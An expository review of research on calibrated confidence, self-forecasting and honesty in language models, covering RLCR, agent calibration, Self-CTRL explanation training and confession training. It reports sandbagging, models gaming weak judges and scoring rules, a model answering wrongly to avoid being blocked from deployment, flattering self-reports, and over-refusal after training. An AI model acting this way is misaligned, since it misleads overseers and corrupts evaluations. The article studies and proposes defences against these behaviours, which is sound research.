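The RLCR model's confidences were less coherent on unfamiliar questions. If a model gives several different answers to a question with one right answer, its confidences in them should add up to at most 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but tended to exceed it on other datasets, though by less than the correctness-only model's. A tester who reads any one of these confidences as the model's belief would have to explain why it conflicts with the others.

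Lee and Lee (2026) trained models with RLCR to compare it with their own method, *RL-ARC*, and found a larger loss of accuracy. On maths tests, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with correctness-only training. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, the figures were 52.1% and 59.5%. The two models' calibration errors on unfamiliar kinds of question were still 0.20 and 0.28.

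This doesn't contradict the theorem, which identifies the response with the highest expected reward but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The shape of p² may partly explain the lower accuracy. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under correctness-only training, so RLCR adds little reward for improving on questions that are very hard for the model.

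### Training on every confidence level, or every threshold

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model feedback on every possible confidence at once, whereas reinforcement learning gives feedback only on the one the model states. After the model answers, the method takes the probabilities the model assigns to the 101 possible next tokens from "0" to "100". It computes the squared error each token would incur and averages these errors, weighted by the probabilities. Fine-tuning then reduces that average.

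Li and colleagues prove that a model minimises its expected squared error by putting all its probability on the confidence token closest to the answer's actual chance of being right, rather than randomising between tokens. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, always writing "40" gives an expected error of 0.24. Writing "100" 40% of the time and "0" otherwise gives the same average confidence, but an expected error of 0.48.

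ConfTuner computes the error after the answer is fixed, so the model gets no direct reward for answering wrongly. In tests on HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B remained badly overconfident even though the score was proper and the test questions were of the kind used in training.

The threshold-averaged reward of Wu and colleagues, 2ry − r², is the same as RLCR's y − (r − y)². Their logarithmic version likewise adds a bonus for right answers to the logarithmic score, apart from scaling. With cut-offs at 1% and 99%, the bonus is ln 99, or about 4.6, which is just enough to meet Damani and colleagues' condition. The logarithmic score is therefore usable if its range is limited and the bonus for right answers is large enough.

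Before averaging over thresholds, Wu and colleagues tried putting a threshold in the prompt and telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded it. Training with this instruction largely failed. The model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. It did better when it stated a confidence and a program applied the threshold afterwards.

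### Confidence at each step of a long task

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, taking actions and reading the results. Confidence stated only at the end comes too late to stop a failing attempt, so developers want the agent to forecast its chance of success at every step.

A reward for accurate confidence has to specify whether the agent is forecasting the success of each step or of the whole task. If each of ten steps had a 95% chance of being right, errors were independent, and any error made the task fail, the task would succeed about 60% of the time. But agents repair some mistakes, and one mistake can cause others. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that whether a step achieved its purpose may depend on what happens later. Accurate confidence in each step is therefore not enough to give accurate confidence in the whole task.

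The alternative is to ask at every step for the probability that the whole task will succeed. Raghu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, proposes scoring each forecast with a strictly proper rule and adding up the scores with positive weights. The agent then maximises its expected total by reporting its current probability at each step. Scoring only the average forecast doesn't have this property, because an agent whose honest forecasts are 30% and then 70% would get the same score for reporting them in the opposite order.

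Adding up scores across steps makes deliberate failure more attractive, because the calibration term counts once per step. Suppose an agent makes ten forecasts, each with a weight of 1, and earns one point for success. By the earlier formula, if its chance of success is below 90%, it would do better to fail on purpose and forecast 0% each time.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) keeps the rewards for task success and calibration in proportion by crediting each step with the task's outcome as well as the step's own calibration score. Most of the work used Qwen2.5-7B, including live training in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In ALFWorld, the agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no drop in its success rate. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less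 able to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

The rewards in the live training weren't strictly proper, because each included an extra term to keep the confidences spread out or away from the extremes. One version added a bonus of up to 0.10 for confidence near 50%. Under that reward, an agent certain to fail would do best by stating about 14%, and an agent with a 40% chance of success would do best by stating 43%.

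Hathidara also compared six rewards using recordings of an online-shopping task. The three strictly proper scores gave ranking accuracies of 0.83 to 0.88, and absolute error, which is improper, gave 0.84. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the confidences, so this result doesn't show that properness is unimportant. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports that recalibrating an agent's confidences changed its ranking accuracy by 0.3 standard errors and its strictly proper score by 43 standard errors.

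That study also found that scoring only finished runs can leave out much of the evidence. In one shopping benchmark, this excluded 47% of the runs, and those runs were about three times as long as the others.

### Confidence before an attempt

A model that could predict its failures could decline a task or ask for help. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models can do this, using 1,140 short programming tasks. They asked each model for its chance of solving each task and separately had it attempt the task. They turned off hidden reasoning, because a model might otherwise solve the task before making its forecast. All the models were overconfident, but most could partly distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling these tasks apart, except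 in Anthropic's Claude family.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts, one after another, and let them accept or decline each one. Each success earned a dollar and each failure lost one. The tasks were chosen so that each model could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made money. GPT-4.1 continued to accept nearly all of them and roughly broke even. Even after seeing their own failures, all the models predicted success more than half the time.

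The models made roughly rational decisions given their stated confidence, allowing for some risk aversion. This is evidence that the stated numbers reflect something that guides the models' choices, although Barkan and colleagues caution that the numbers may not correspond to a "true confidence".

In a third experiment, models repaired real software in up to 70 steps and stated their confidence after each step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

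Results from 2026 still show overconfidence. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to forecast their success on computer tasks before starting. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2, among the strongest models with publicly available weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. GLM-5.2's average quadratic score on the first benchmark was −0.21. If it had known its average success rate, 72.8%, and forecast that for every task, it would have scored slightly better, at about −0.198. None of the three was a leading closed model.

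In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. Their confidence had fallen to 65% by the end. A developer who relied on the halfway forecasts would have let most of the failing attempts continue.

### Calibrated about answers, dishonest about other things

RLCR scores a model's confidence in its answers, but not its descriptions of its own behavior. The invented chat model could be right on 62% of questions, state 62% confidence in its answers, and still tell users that it gives in to pushback only 5% of the time.

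Training on one subject might improve honesty on another. Wu and colleagues call calibration a transferable skill because a small model trained on maths was about as well calibrated on factual questions as much larger models, including Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. But a model has little to gain from misstating its confidence in maths or trivia. If its training has also rewarded reassuring descriptions of itself, it has an incentive to misreport its faults when users ask about them, and practice on trivia may do nothing to counter that.

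Accurate confidence also doesn't show that a model has privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an outside observer with the same data lacks. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the separate confidence model read only the question and another model's response, yet it was almost as well calibrated on HotpotQA as the model trained with RLCR.

If the answer key contains a popular misconception, a model that recognises the mistake gets the highest reward by repeating it with high confidence. Its confidence is then an honest forecast of the grade, even though it believes the answer is false.

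Better calibration could help a model deceive its evaluators. Barkan and colleagues discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. To hit a chosen score, the model has to predict which questions it can solve. An overconfident model would also fail some questions it meant to get right, and so get a suspiciously low score. A well-calibrated model could score much closer to its target.

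## Ways to stop the forecast from shaping the behaviour

A self-forecast can affect the behaviour it describes in several ways. The model may read its own forecast and act accordingly. Training on the score may make the model more predictable. Someone may change the model's situation by acting on the forecast. And because the model produces both the forecast and the behaviour, it can choose them together to get a high score. Most remedies block one or two of these routes, and the last is the hardest to block.

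### Separate conversations and frozen weights

The simplest precaution is to ask for the forecast in one conversation and run the pushback test in new ones that contain no trace of it. The chat model then reads the same text in the test whatever number it gave, so the number can't influence its behaviour through that text.

The tester also freezes the model's weights until all the runs are over. Otherwise, training on the forecast's reward could change the model's behaviour before the tester measures it.

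With both precautions, changing the forecast alone no longer changes the outcome. If the model gives in on 40% of runs, it gets the highest expected score under a strictly proper rule by forecasting 40%.

Even if the model can't see its forecast, the forecast may still shape its behaviour, because the same weights produce both. Suppose the model acts to get a high score and can distinguish a test run from a conversation with a user. It can infer its forecast without seeing it, so it can forecast 0% and avoid the behaviour on every test run, which earns a perfect score.

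To match its behaviour to its forecast, the model has to recognise the test, aim for a good score during it, and predict what it will forecast. The tester can make the test harder to recognise by using conversations that look ordinary, but it is better to measure how often the behaviour occurs in conversations that users had before anyone planned to ask for a forecast.

The problem can also arise in a model that does not plan. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways in which forecasters might come to exploit their influence even if no training step directly rewards it. One is selection among models. Suppose a developer trains three versions of the chat model and keeps the one with the best forecasting score. All three forecast honestly, but they give in 40%, 5% and 95% of the time. Their expected quadratic scores are −0.24, −0.0475 and −0.0475, so the version that nearly always gives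 in is tied for the best score. Freezing the weights therefore prevents the problem within a single test, but not when a series of tests determines which model the developer keeps.

### Training the explanation or the behaviour

If a model's self-report and its behaviour disagree, a developer can change either one. In June 2026, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, described a training method that keeps these two options apart:

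1. The model explains how it handles a certain kind of input.
2. In a separate conversation, the model responds to an actual input of that kind.
3. A consistency function scores how well the explanation predicts the response.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring explanations, high-scoring responses or both more likely.

The objective is the average consistency score over many such pairs. The update for each pair has two parts, one that changes the probability of the explanation and one that changes the probability of the response. Explanation training leaves out the update to the response, and behaviour training leaves out the update to the explanation.

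Suppose a developer applies the method to the chat model, with the quadratic score as the consistency function. In explanation training, a forecast of 40% scores higher on average than a forecast of 5%, so training moves the forecast towards 40%. The rate at which the model gives in does not change.

In behaviour training, the forecast stays at 5%. Holding out then earns more than giving in on every run, so the reward pushes the rate of giving in down to 0%. If the model had forecast 60%, the same training would have taught it to give in every time.

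Behaviour training treats the model's self-report as a promise and trains the model to keep it, which may be what a developer wants. But if the model says 5% and training then changes its behaviour to match, the match isn't evidence that the 5% was honest when the model first said it. Only explanation training compares the model's self-reports with behaviour that the comparison isn't supposed to change.

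### Coins with a hidden bias

Pres and colleagues first tried explanation training on a task with a strictly proper score. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads between 10% and 90%. For 50 coins, the training examples gave both sequences of flips and the chance of heads. For the other 50, the examples gave only flips. The model learned to produce flips for these coins but was bad at stating their chance of heads.

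Explanation training used 40 of those 50 coins and kept ten for the final test. The model wrote a sequence of flips for a coin and, separately, several candidate statements of the chance of heads. Each candidate's reward was its average logarithmic score on those flips, so the reward depended on the model's own flips and not on the correct answer.

R² is 1 if every stated probability matches the model's own rate of heads, 0 if the statements do no better than giving every coin the average, and negative if they do worse. For the ten coins kept back, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model that had learned the correct chances for the other 90 coins reached 0.62, so scoring the model against its own flips worked about as well as teaching it the correct chances.

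If the model's rates on those ten coins were about as spread out as the coins' actual chances, the typical error fell from about 22 percentage points to 15. An error of 15 points is small enough to tell 5% from 40%, but not 30% from 40%. Ten coins also give only a rough estimate of R².

The experiment shows that a model can learn to state rates that previously appeared only in its behaviour. It doesn't show that a model will report a fault, because no chance of heads makes the model look better than any other.

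### Rules about refusing requests

In the second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote two or three sentences describing how it handled a category of sensitive requests, including what it would refuse. A jury then judged whether its responses followed the stated rule. The jury was the same model prompted with eight different instructions, each favouring or rejecting a moral theory such as utilitarianism.

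Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as an outside auditor, read each rule and wrote new requests close to the rule's boundary, some of which the model should refuse. Before training, the model refused only 36% of the requests that, according to its rule, it would refuse. After explanation training, it refused 92% of them and still answered 99% of the requests that its rule allowed.

Gemini also predicted refusals on 400 borderline requests, with and without being shown the rule. The last column of the table gives failures on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

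| What training updated | Predicted refusals that occurred | Change in Gemini's errors after reading the rule | HarmBench failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 36% | 9% more | 15.0% |
| Explanations | 92% | 81% fewer | slightly reduced |
| Both | 91% | 66% fewer | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | 62% | 29% more | 0.5% |

Behaviour training made the model much safer, but the model then refused about 10% of harmless requests. The training also made the model easier to predict. Without an explanation, Gemini's accuracy was 73.0% for the original model, 73.2% after explanation training and 78.5% after behaviour training. With 400 requests, the 5.5-point difference could be partly chance, but the theory predicts such an increase when a reward for consistency also trains the behaviour.

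Training the explanations also changed the behaviour. HarmBench failures fell somewhat, even though Pres and colleagues penalised drift from the original responses. The explanations and the behaviour depend on the same weights, so a tester should measure the behaviour again after this training.

Pres and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and left the original network unchanged. A tester may therefore be able to control the behaviour more strictly by switching the adapter off for the behaviour runs, which would keep the behaviour exactly the same. But the forecasts would then come from a slightly different model, so it would be less clear which model's beliefs they expressed.

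### Accurate rules that say little

Explanation training sometimes made the model's rules consistent with its behaviour by making them irrelevant to the request. For example, the model was asked for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise, and wrote it both before and after training. After training, its rule for requests about human control over AI was that it would not provide instructions for hacking credit card systems or physically harming people. The jury gave this rule full marks because the policy did neither, but the rule doesn't show how the model treats requests to put an AI in charge.

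In early attempts, models also tended to give the same vague rule for everything, such as "be safe". Pres and colleagues countered this by asking for concrete criteria and using jurors with opposing views, who were less likely to agree on what a vague rule meant.

The jury's score allows these evasions because it isn't a proper score. Jurors judge whether a response follows a rule, and a rule that forbids almost nothing is easy to follow. Under a strictly proper score, the rule would have to assign each response a probability, and a vague rule would score worse because it doesn't separate the requests the model refuses from those it answers. Pres and colleagues tried asking jurors for such probabilities, but the answers varied too little to be useful in training. They call the loss of this predictive interpretation their biggest limitation.

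The method also needs examples of the model both complying and refusing. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every training request, so a vague rule scored about as well as a precise one, and its trained rules hardly helped Gemini. Someone training the chat model to describe when it gives in would likewise need some questions on which it doesn't.

### Forecasts for each possible response

If a forecast affects the outcome by influencing somebody's decision, the forecaster can give a separate probability for each possible decision. In the simplified epidemic, no single forecast could be correct, but "0% with distancing and 100% without" is correct whatever the policymakers do.

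Boeken and colleagues call an outcome forecast-invariant if its probability, given the decision, doesn't depend on the forecast. They prove that if we know only which things influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the decision accounts for every path from the forecast to the outcome. For example, if an outbreak forecast also makes people wash their hands, there may be no correct forecast that conditions only on distancing.

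An ordinary proper rule can still reward a forecaster for steering the decision, as with the epidemiologist's forecasts. Suppose a manager picks whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success, and the actual chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the manager picks the first project and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is −0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first project has only a 20% chance but reports the second honestly, the manager picks the second and the expected score rises to −0.1875. The manager never tries the first project, so the false forecast is never tested.

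In that example, the forecaster lies only about the project that the manager rejects. Boeken and colleagues prove that lying about the chosen project can also raise the forecaster's score. Suppose one project has a 50% chance of success and another has a 10% chance, and the manager takes the second only if the forecast for it is exactly 11%. The honest forecast leads to the first project and scores −0.25 on average. Saying 11% leads to the second and scores −0.0901 on average. A scoring rule that works for every manager has to work even for one with this odd habit. The same argument rules out any ordinary rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of something predictable can outscore a correct forecast of something less predictable. It also holds when the manager chooses partly at random.

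One solution is to give the forecaster the manager's payoff plus a small, strictly proper score for the project the manager chose. In the example with chances of 50% and 25%, suppose success is worth 1 to the manager and the added score is 0.2 × [1 − (r − y)²]. An honest forecaster then earns 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 on average, while one who steers the manager to the second project earns 0.25 + 0.1625 = 0.4125. The added score must be small enough that the forecaster never gives up a better project to improve it. The designer therefore needs to know what the manager wants and the smallest difference in value between any two projects.

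Conditional forecasts suit some questions about the chat model, such as how often it would give in under each of two sets of instructions. The developer could then deploy it with the better set. But if the model is choosing its behaviour to match its forecast, conditioning on the instructions doesn't account for the forecast's influence on that behaviour. The forecast would have to condition on the model's own choice, and "if I give in, I give in" is uninformative. Rewarding the model with a share of the developer's payoff would also influence its behaviour, because it would give the model a direct reason to hold out more often.

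### Scoring the gap and not the outcome

Boeken and colleagues' other repair applies more directly to self-forecasts. The expected quadratic score is −(r − q)² − q(1 − q), and the second term rewards predictable behaviour. They propose scoring only the first term, the squared gap between the forecast and the actual rate.

The tester doesn't know q, but can estimate the squared gap from repeated runs. If the model gives in on a share m of n runs, the estimate is

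(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The subtraction removes the part of the squared difference that comes from sampling noise. In the invented test, m is 0.40 and n is 100, so the estimated gap is −0.0024 for a forecast of 40% and 0.1201 for a forecast of 5%. A single estimate can be slightly negative, but on average the formula gives exactly (r − q)².

This holds even for two runs per forecast. Suppose the model forecasts 40% and actually gives in 40% of the time. The estimate is 0.36 if it gives in on both runs, −0.24 if it gives in on one and 0.16 if it gives in on neither. These outcomes have probabilities of 16%, 48% and 36%, so the estimate averages zero.

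An honest forecaster now expects a penalty of zero at every rate. The model in the earlier example naturally gives in 30% of the time and loses 5(q − 0.30)² if it changes its rate to q. It moved to 25% under the ordinary quadratic score, but it stays at 30% under this one because it gains nothing by moving.

The model can still close the gap between its forecast and its behaviour by changing either one. If it forecasts that it will give in 5% of the time but does so 40% of the time, it can reduce the penalty by raising the forecast or by giving in less often. A model with another incentive to give a flattering forecast may change its behaviour instead of the forecast. Developers can combine this score with explanation training so that the score trains only the forecast.

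The runs also have to be independent. With two runs per forecast, a model that always gave in on exactly one of them and forecast 50% would have an estimated gap of −0.25 every time, which beats an honest forecaster. The model can't arrange this if the two conversations start identically and the software draws the model's words at random, but it might if the prompts included run numbers.

### Making predictors compete

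Hudson's solution is to give each predictor its own proper score minus the average score of the others. If one predictor steers events towards an outcome that is easier to predict, all the proper scores rise together, so no predictor gains from the steering.

In the example of the two projects, suppose the manager asks two predictors and believes the more optimistic forecast for each project. If both are honest, both expect a score of zero. If one claims that the first project has a 20% chance, the manager still chooses it because the other says 50%, and the liar expects to lose by 0.3², or 0.09. They can't profit from telling the same lie either, because both would score zero and either could gain 0.09 by switching to the truth.

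Hudson proves that, with at least two predictors who know the actual probabilities, the manager gets the best option and an honest forecast for it. Among rules that treat all predictors, options and outcomes alike, only this kind of competition has that effect.

Hudson also tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A model trained normally learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and its forecasts got worse overall. Competitive training prevented this. It also worked when both predictions came from one model, with different parts of the network switched off at random for each. In a model that had already learned to manipulate, competition between two such predictions removed the behaviour faster than training in which forecasts had no influence.

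In Hudson's setting, the manager acts and the predictors only predict. If one predictor is also the actor, competition can make its behaviour worse. Suppose a rival forecasts, based on earlier tests, that the chat model will give in 40% of the time. The chat model can choose its rate q and forecast it correctly, so under the quadratic score it beats the rival by (0.40 − q)² on average. This margin is zero if the model keeps to its usual rate, 0.16 if it never gives in and 0.36 if it always does, so the competition rewards it most for abandoning every correct answer.

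A rival that had all the chat model's information would also predict the change, and the advantage would disappear. Another copy of the same model could serve as this rival, but not if training has taught every copy to report 5%. The copies would then all tie at zero, and none would report the 40% that would win.

### Fixed pay and an audit

Chan showed that audits don't make strictly proper rules work when forecasts influence events, but found that audits do work with fixed pay. The forecaster receives the same amount whatever happens, and so has no stake in the outcome, but pays a penalty if an audit finds a misreport. Chan assumes that the chance of failing the audit is zero for the correct probability and grows with the distance from it, which makes the correct probability the best report.

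Chan notes that it is not clear exactly how to fine an algorithm, and that the audit assumes the auditor has some knowledge of the true probability. If the auditor already knew that probability for an election or an epidemic, there would be little need for a forecaster.

Both problems are smaller in the pushback test. A developer can penalise a model in training by lowering its reward, and can measure its rate by running it a few hundred times. The forecast is needed only to test whether the model states that rate correctly when it is rewarded for accuracy.

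The tester should measure the rate before asking for the forecast. If a model gave in on 40% of the earlier runs, changing its behaviour afterwards doesn't affect the audit, so its best forecast is 40%. The penalty is then similar to the squared gap that Boeken and colleagues estimate, except that the behaviour comes before the forecast.

### Confessions about a finished answer

A report made after the behaviour is finished can't change it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method based on such reports. The model answers a user as usual, then receives a request for a confession. In the confession, it lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, says whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

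A separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty. The grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer, and nothing in the confession can lower that reward. If the model cheats on a programming task and the confession reports it, the model can receive both rewards. At least during training, this removes the incentive to hide a fault to protect the answer's reward.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its misbehaviour that it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

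In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. During training, the judge missed more and more of these failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

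*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the difficulty of the tasks. Writing and checking a correct solution may be hard, but a model that cheated can easily point to where it did so, and a judge can easily check a specific admission. A false denial succeeds only if the judge looks for problems and misses the cheating.

Their follow-up tests compared confessions before and after training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to say that it had failed a specific instruction. On a test of sandbagging, the confessions seemed to get worse. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out its motive, which an evaluator would most want to know. It had answered wrongly to avoid a high score that would have stopped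 its deployment.

According to OpenAI, almost all the failures to confess came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. The tests therefore contained little deliberate lying for the training to correct, and the improvement may have come from more thorough reports rather than more honest ones. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tried reserving a separate output for honesty in models they had trained or prompted to lie. This worked no better than training the models to be more honest in general, and the models repeated some of the same lies in the separate output.

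### Why a judged confession is not a strictly proper score

A judge scores a confession without an observed outcome or a correct answer to check it against. According to Barak and colleagues, a model that cheated scores better on average by confessing only if the judge accepts honest confessions more often than false denials. If the judge accepts 95% of honest confessions and 50% of false denials, the model does better to confess. If the cheating is so subtle that the judge accepts 97% of false denials, the model does better to deny it. The incentive to confess is therefore weakest for misbehaviour that the model can hide well.

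The correction for an unreliable grader doesn't solve this, because a model that has just cheated may be able to predict exactly what the grader won't check.

A confession also doesn't have to include a probability. Suppose the judge rewards whichever of "I complied" and "I didn't comply" is correct, which is the zero-one score again. A model that thinks there is a 40% chance it broke an instruction does best to say that it complied, and so does a model that puts the chance at 5%. The judge also gives credit for listing uncertainties in the confession, but no formula penalises a model for calling a 40% chance a slight doubt.

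The tester doesn't need this kind of judge for the chat model. An answer key shows whether the model's original answer was correct, and a simple check shows whether the model abandoned it. The tester can then ask the model for the probability that it gave in during a finished run, and score that probability with the quadratic rule. But if the model can read the transcript, it can answer without knowing anything about itself, as could any other model that read the same text.

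It would be more informative to ask the model, in a new conversation and without showing it the transcripts, how many of 100 earlier runs ended with it giving in. Those runs are over, so neither its answer nor any later change in its behaviour can affect the count. The model could still have behaved differently in those runs because it expected to be asked about them. It would have had the least reason to expect this in ordinary conversations from before the test existed.

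## What a mismatch between report, forecast and behaviour shows

Suppose the tester has taken these precautions with the invented chat model. It tells users that it abandons a correct answer under pushback 5% of the time. Under a strictly proper score it forecasts 40%, and it gave in on 40 of 100 runs that were over before it made the forecast. The argument that the 5% was dishonest goes like this:

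1. The scored forecast of 40% states what the model believes.
2. The self-report of 5% states something else.
3. Both answers are about the same behaviour in the same kind of conversation.
4. The model had the same belief when it gave the two answers.
5. So the self-report was not what the model believed.

The measured rate supports the claim that the forecast reflects a belief, though it isn't one of the premises. A model that forecasts 40% and gives in 40% of the time probably has some information about its own behaviour. The match could also be luck, so the tester should ask about several kinds of question. If the model forecasts 60% for history and 20% for arithmetic, gives in at those rates, and still reports 5% to users for both, luck is a poor explanation for the accurate forecasts.

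The measured rate also helps if the model has learned in training to exaggerate its faults, as could happen if graders reward confessions too freely. Such a model might believe its rate is 5% but forecast 40%, and the forecast would probably be far above the measured rate. An outside stake against admitting faults is less of a worry here because it lowers the forecast towards the flattering self-report, which can hide a mismatch but can't create one.

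Whether the model lied depends on the definition of lying. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic count any statement that the model believes to be false, so their definition requires no further evidence. Ren and colleagues also require that the model intend the listener to accept the statement as true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on a still narrower category, strategic deception, which it defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. The three numbers can support the claim that the model said something it didn't believe, but they provide no direct evidence about why it did so.

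### Four patterns

| Pattern | Self-report | Self-forecast | Measured rate | Likeliest reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the self-report is off | 5% | 40% | 40% | The self-report is dishonest |
| Report and forecast agree but miss the behaviour | 5% | 5% | 40% | Ignorance, or the same lie twice |
| All three differ | 5% | 70% | 40% | Confusion |
| All three agree | 40% | 40% | 40% | Nothing detected |

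The strongest sign of dishonesty is a self-report that doesn't match the model's behaviour when its forecast does, because the forecast shows that the model can produce the right number when it is rewarded for accuracy.

When the model gives 5% both times, the tester can try to distinguish ignorance from a consistent lie by giving the score more weight. If an outside stake has pulled the forecast down from 40% to 5%, doubling the quadratic score should raise it to 22.5%. If the model's actual estimate is 5%, the added weight gives it no reason to change its forecast. But the forecast may also stay at 5% because the model ignores the score or because its training never produced any other answer.

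A forecast of 70% is nearly as far from the measured rate as the self-report is, so there is little reason to treat it as what the model believes. Confusion is a less convincing explanation if the self-report is 5%, the forecast is 30% and the measured rate is 40%. A model that believes 40% could have forecast 30% because of a smaller outside stake. The order of the three numbers therefore matters, as well as whether they differ.

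Agreement between report, forecast and behaviour doesn't prove that the model is honest. The model may have changed its behaviour to fit a flattering forecast, or it may be honest about pushback but dishonest about something else.

The table leaves out the model that, like the man at the station, tells a lie that happens to be true. This model reports 5%, forecasts 40% under scoring, and has a measured rate of 5%. The same numbers would also fit a model that is honest with users but forecasts badly under scoring, or one that gives in less often when it recognises a test. The tester should therefore first check whether the measured rate also holds in ordinary use.

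### Explanations that don't involve dishonesty

A mismatch between forecast and behaviour may be sampling noise. If a model forecasts that it will give in 30% of the time and its true rate is 40%, the tester needs about 170 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Telling 5% from 40% takes far fewer runs. In ten runs, the chance of giving in three or more times is about 1% if the true rate is 5%, and 83% if it is 40%. A tester who checks twenty behaviours at the 5% level should expect about one false mismatch even if every forecast is perfect.

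The model's answers can vary, and measuring its behaviour over more runs doesn't reduce that noise. If it gives one user 5% and the next 35%, a single self-report is a poor sample of its answers. The tester has to ask both questions many times and compare the two sets of answers.

A model can honestly give a user and a tester different answers because it reads their questions differently. Suppose users push back in one conversation out of eight, and the model gives in to 40% of objections. It then gives in during 5% of all its conversations. If it thinks the user is asking about all conversations and the tester is asking only about those with an objection, its answers of 5% to the user and 40% to the tester are both honest and correct.

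**Role-play.** A company might deploy the chat model as "Max, the tutor who never wavers". When Max says 5%, the model may be playing a part, without expecting anyone to take the figure as a fact about the software. Or the instructions may have changed what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, partly because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If instructions can change a model's beliefs, the chat model might believe 5% as Max and 40% under the tester's prompt, and report honestly both times.

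A model may have no settled belief for its self-report to contradict. Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues distinguish a model's stated belief, which is its answer to a direct question, from its revealed belief, which they infer from a choice that should depend on the same fact. They trained GPT-3.5 with a judge that was systematically wrong about fruit. The model then said that bananas were green, whether the text it was given said yellow or green. Asked what a child whose favourite colour was yellow should paint, it suggested an apple over a banana, as if it sincerely believed bananas were green. But asked what would add a splash of yellow to a still life, it suggested the banana, as if it knew bananas were yellow, which would make its stated belief a lie.

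**Lack of self-knowledge.** Language models often forecast their own behaviour poorly, and a model with no self-knowledge can still produce the incriminating pattern by chance. A model that picks its forecast at random from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% has about a 27% chance of landing within ten points of a measured rate of 40%. The chance of landing that close to both this rate and a second, separately measured one is about 7%, which is another reason to test several kinds of question.

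**A learned reflex.** Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from animal research. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A model may be like the dog and write "5%" because graders have rewarded it for reassuring answers. The statement would still conflict with its scored forecast, but the model wouldn't be trying to create a false belief.

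### Controls that separate the explanations

Several changes to the test have different expected results depending on what caused the gap.

| Control | If the self-report conceals a belief | If something else explains the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reword both questions | The self-report stays too low | The gap closes or changes direction |
| Ask about chat models in general | 40% for others, 5% for itself | 5% for both |
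| Ask about a harmless habit | Report and forecast agree | They differ here too |
| Vary the stake | The self-report moves with the stake | It stays at 5% |
| Mention that the listener has the test results | The self-report becomes more accurate | It stays at 5% |

Rewording the questions mainly tests whether the model misunderstood them or gives unstable answers. Both questions should define pushback in the same words, give an example, and ask for a number out of 100 conversations in which a user objects without giving a reason. Both should also come with the same operating instructions, so that the model doesn't answer one as Max and the other as an anonymous forecaster.

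The question about other models draws on Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for capable agents in general. If the chat model puts the general rate at 40% and its own at 5%, it can evidently interpret the question and recognise that the behaviour is common. It may still sincerely believe that it is better than average. The scored forecast helps check this, because a sincere belief should appear there too.

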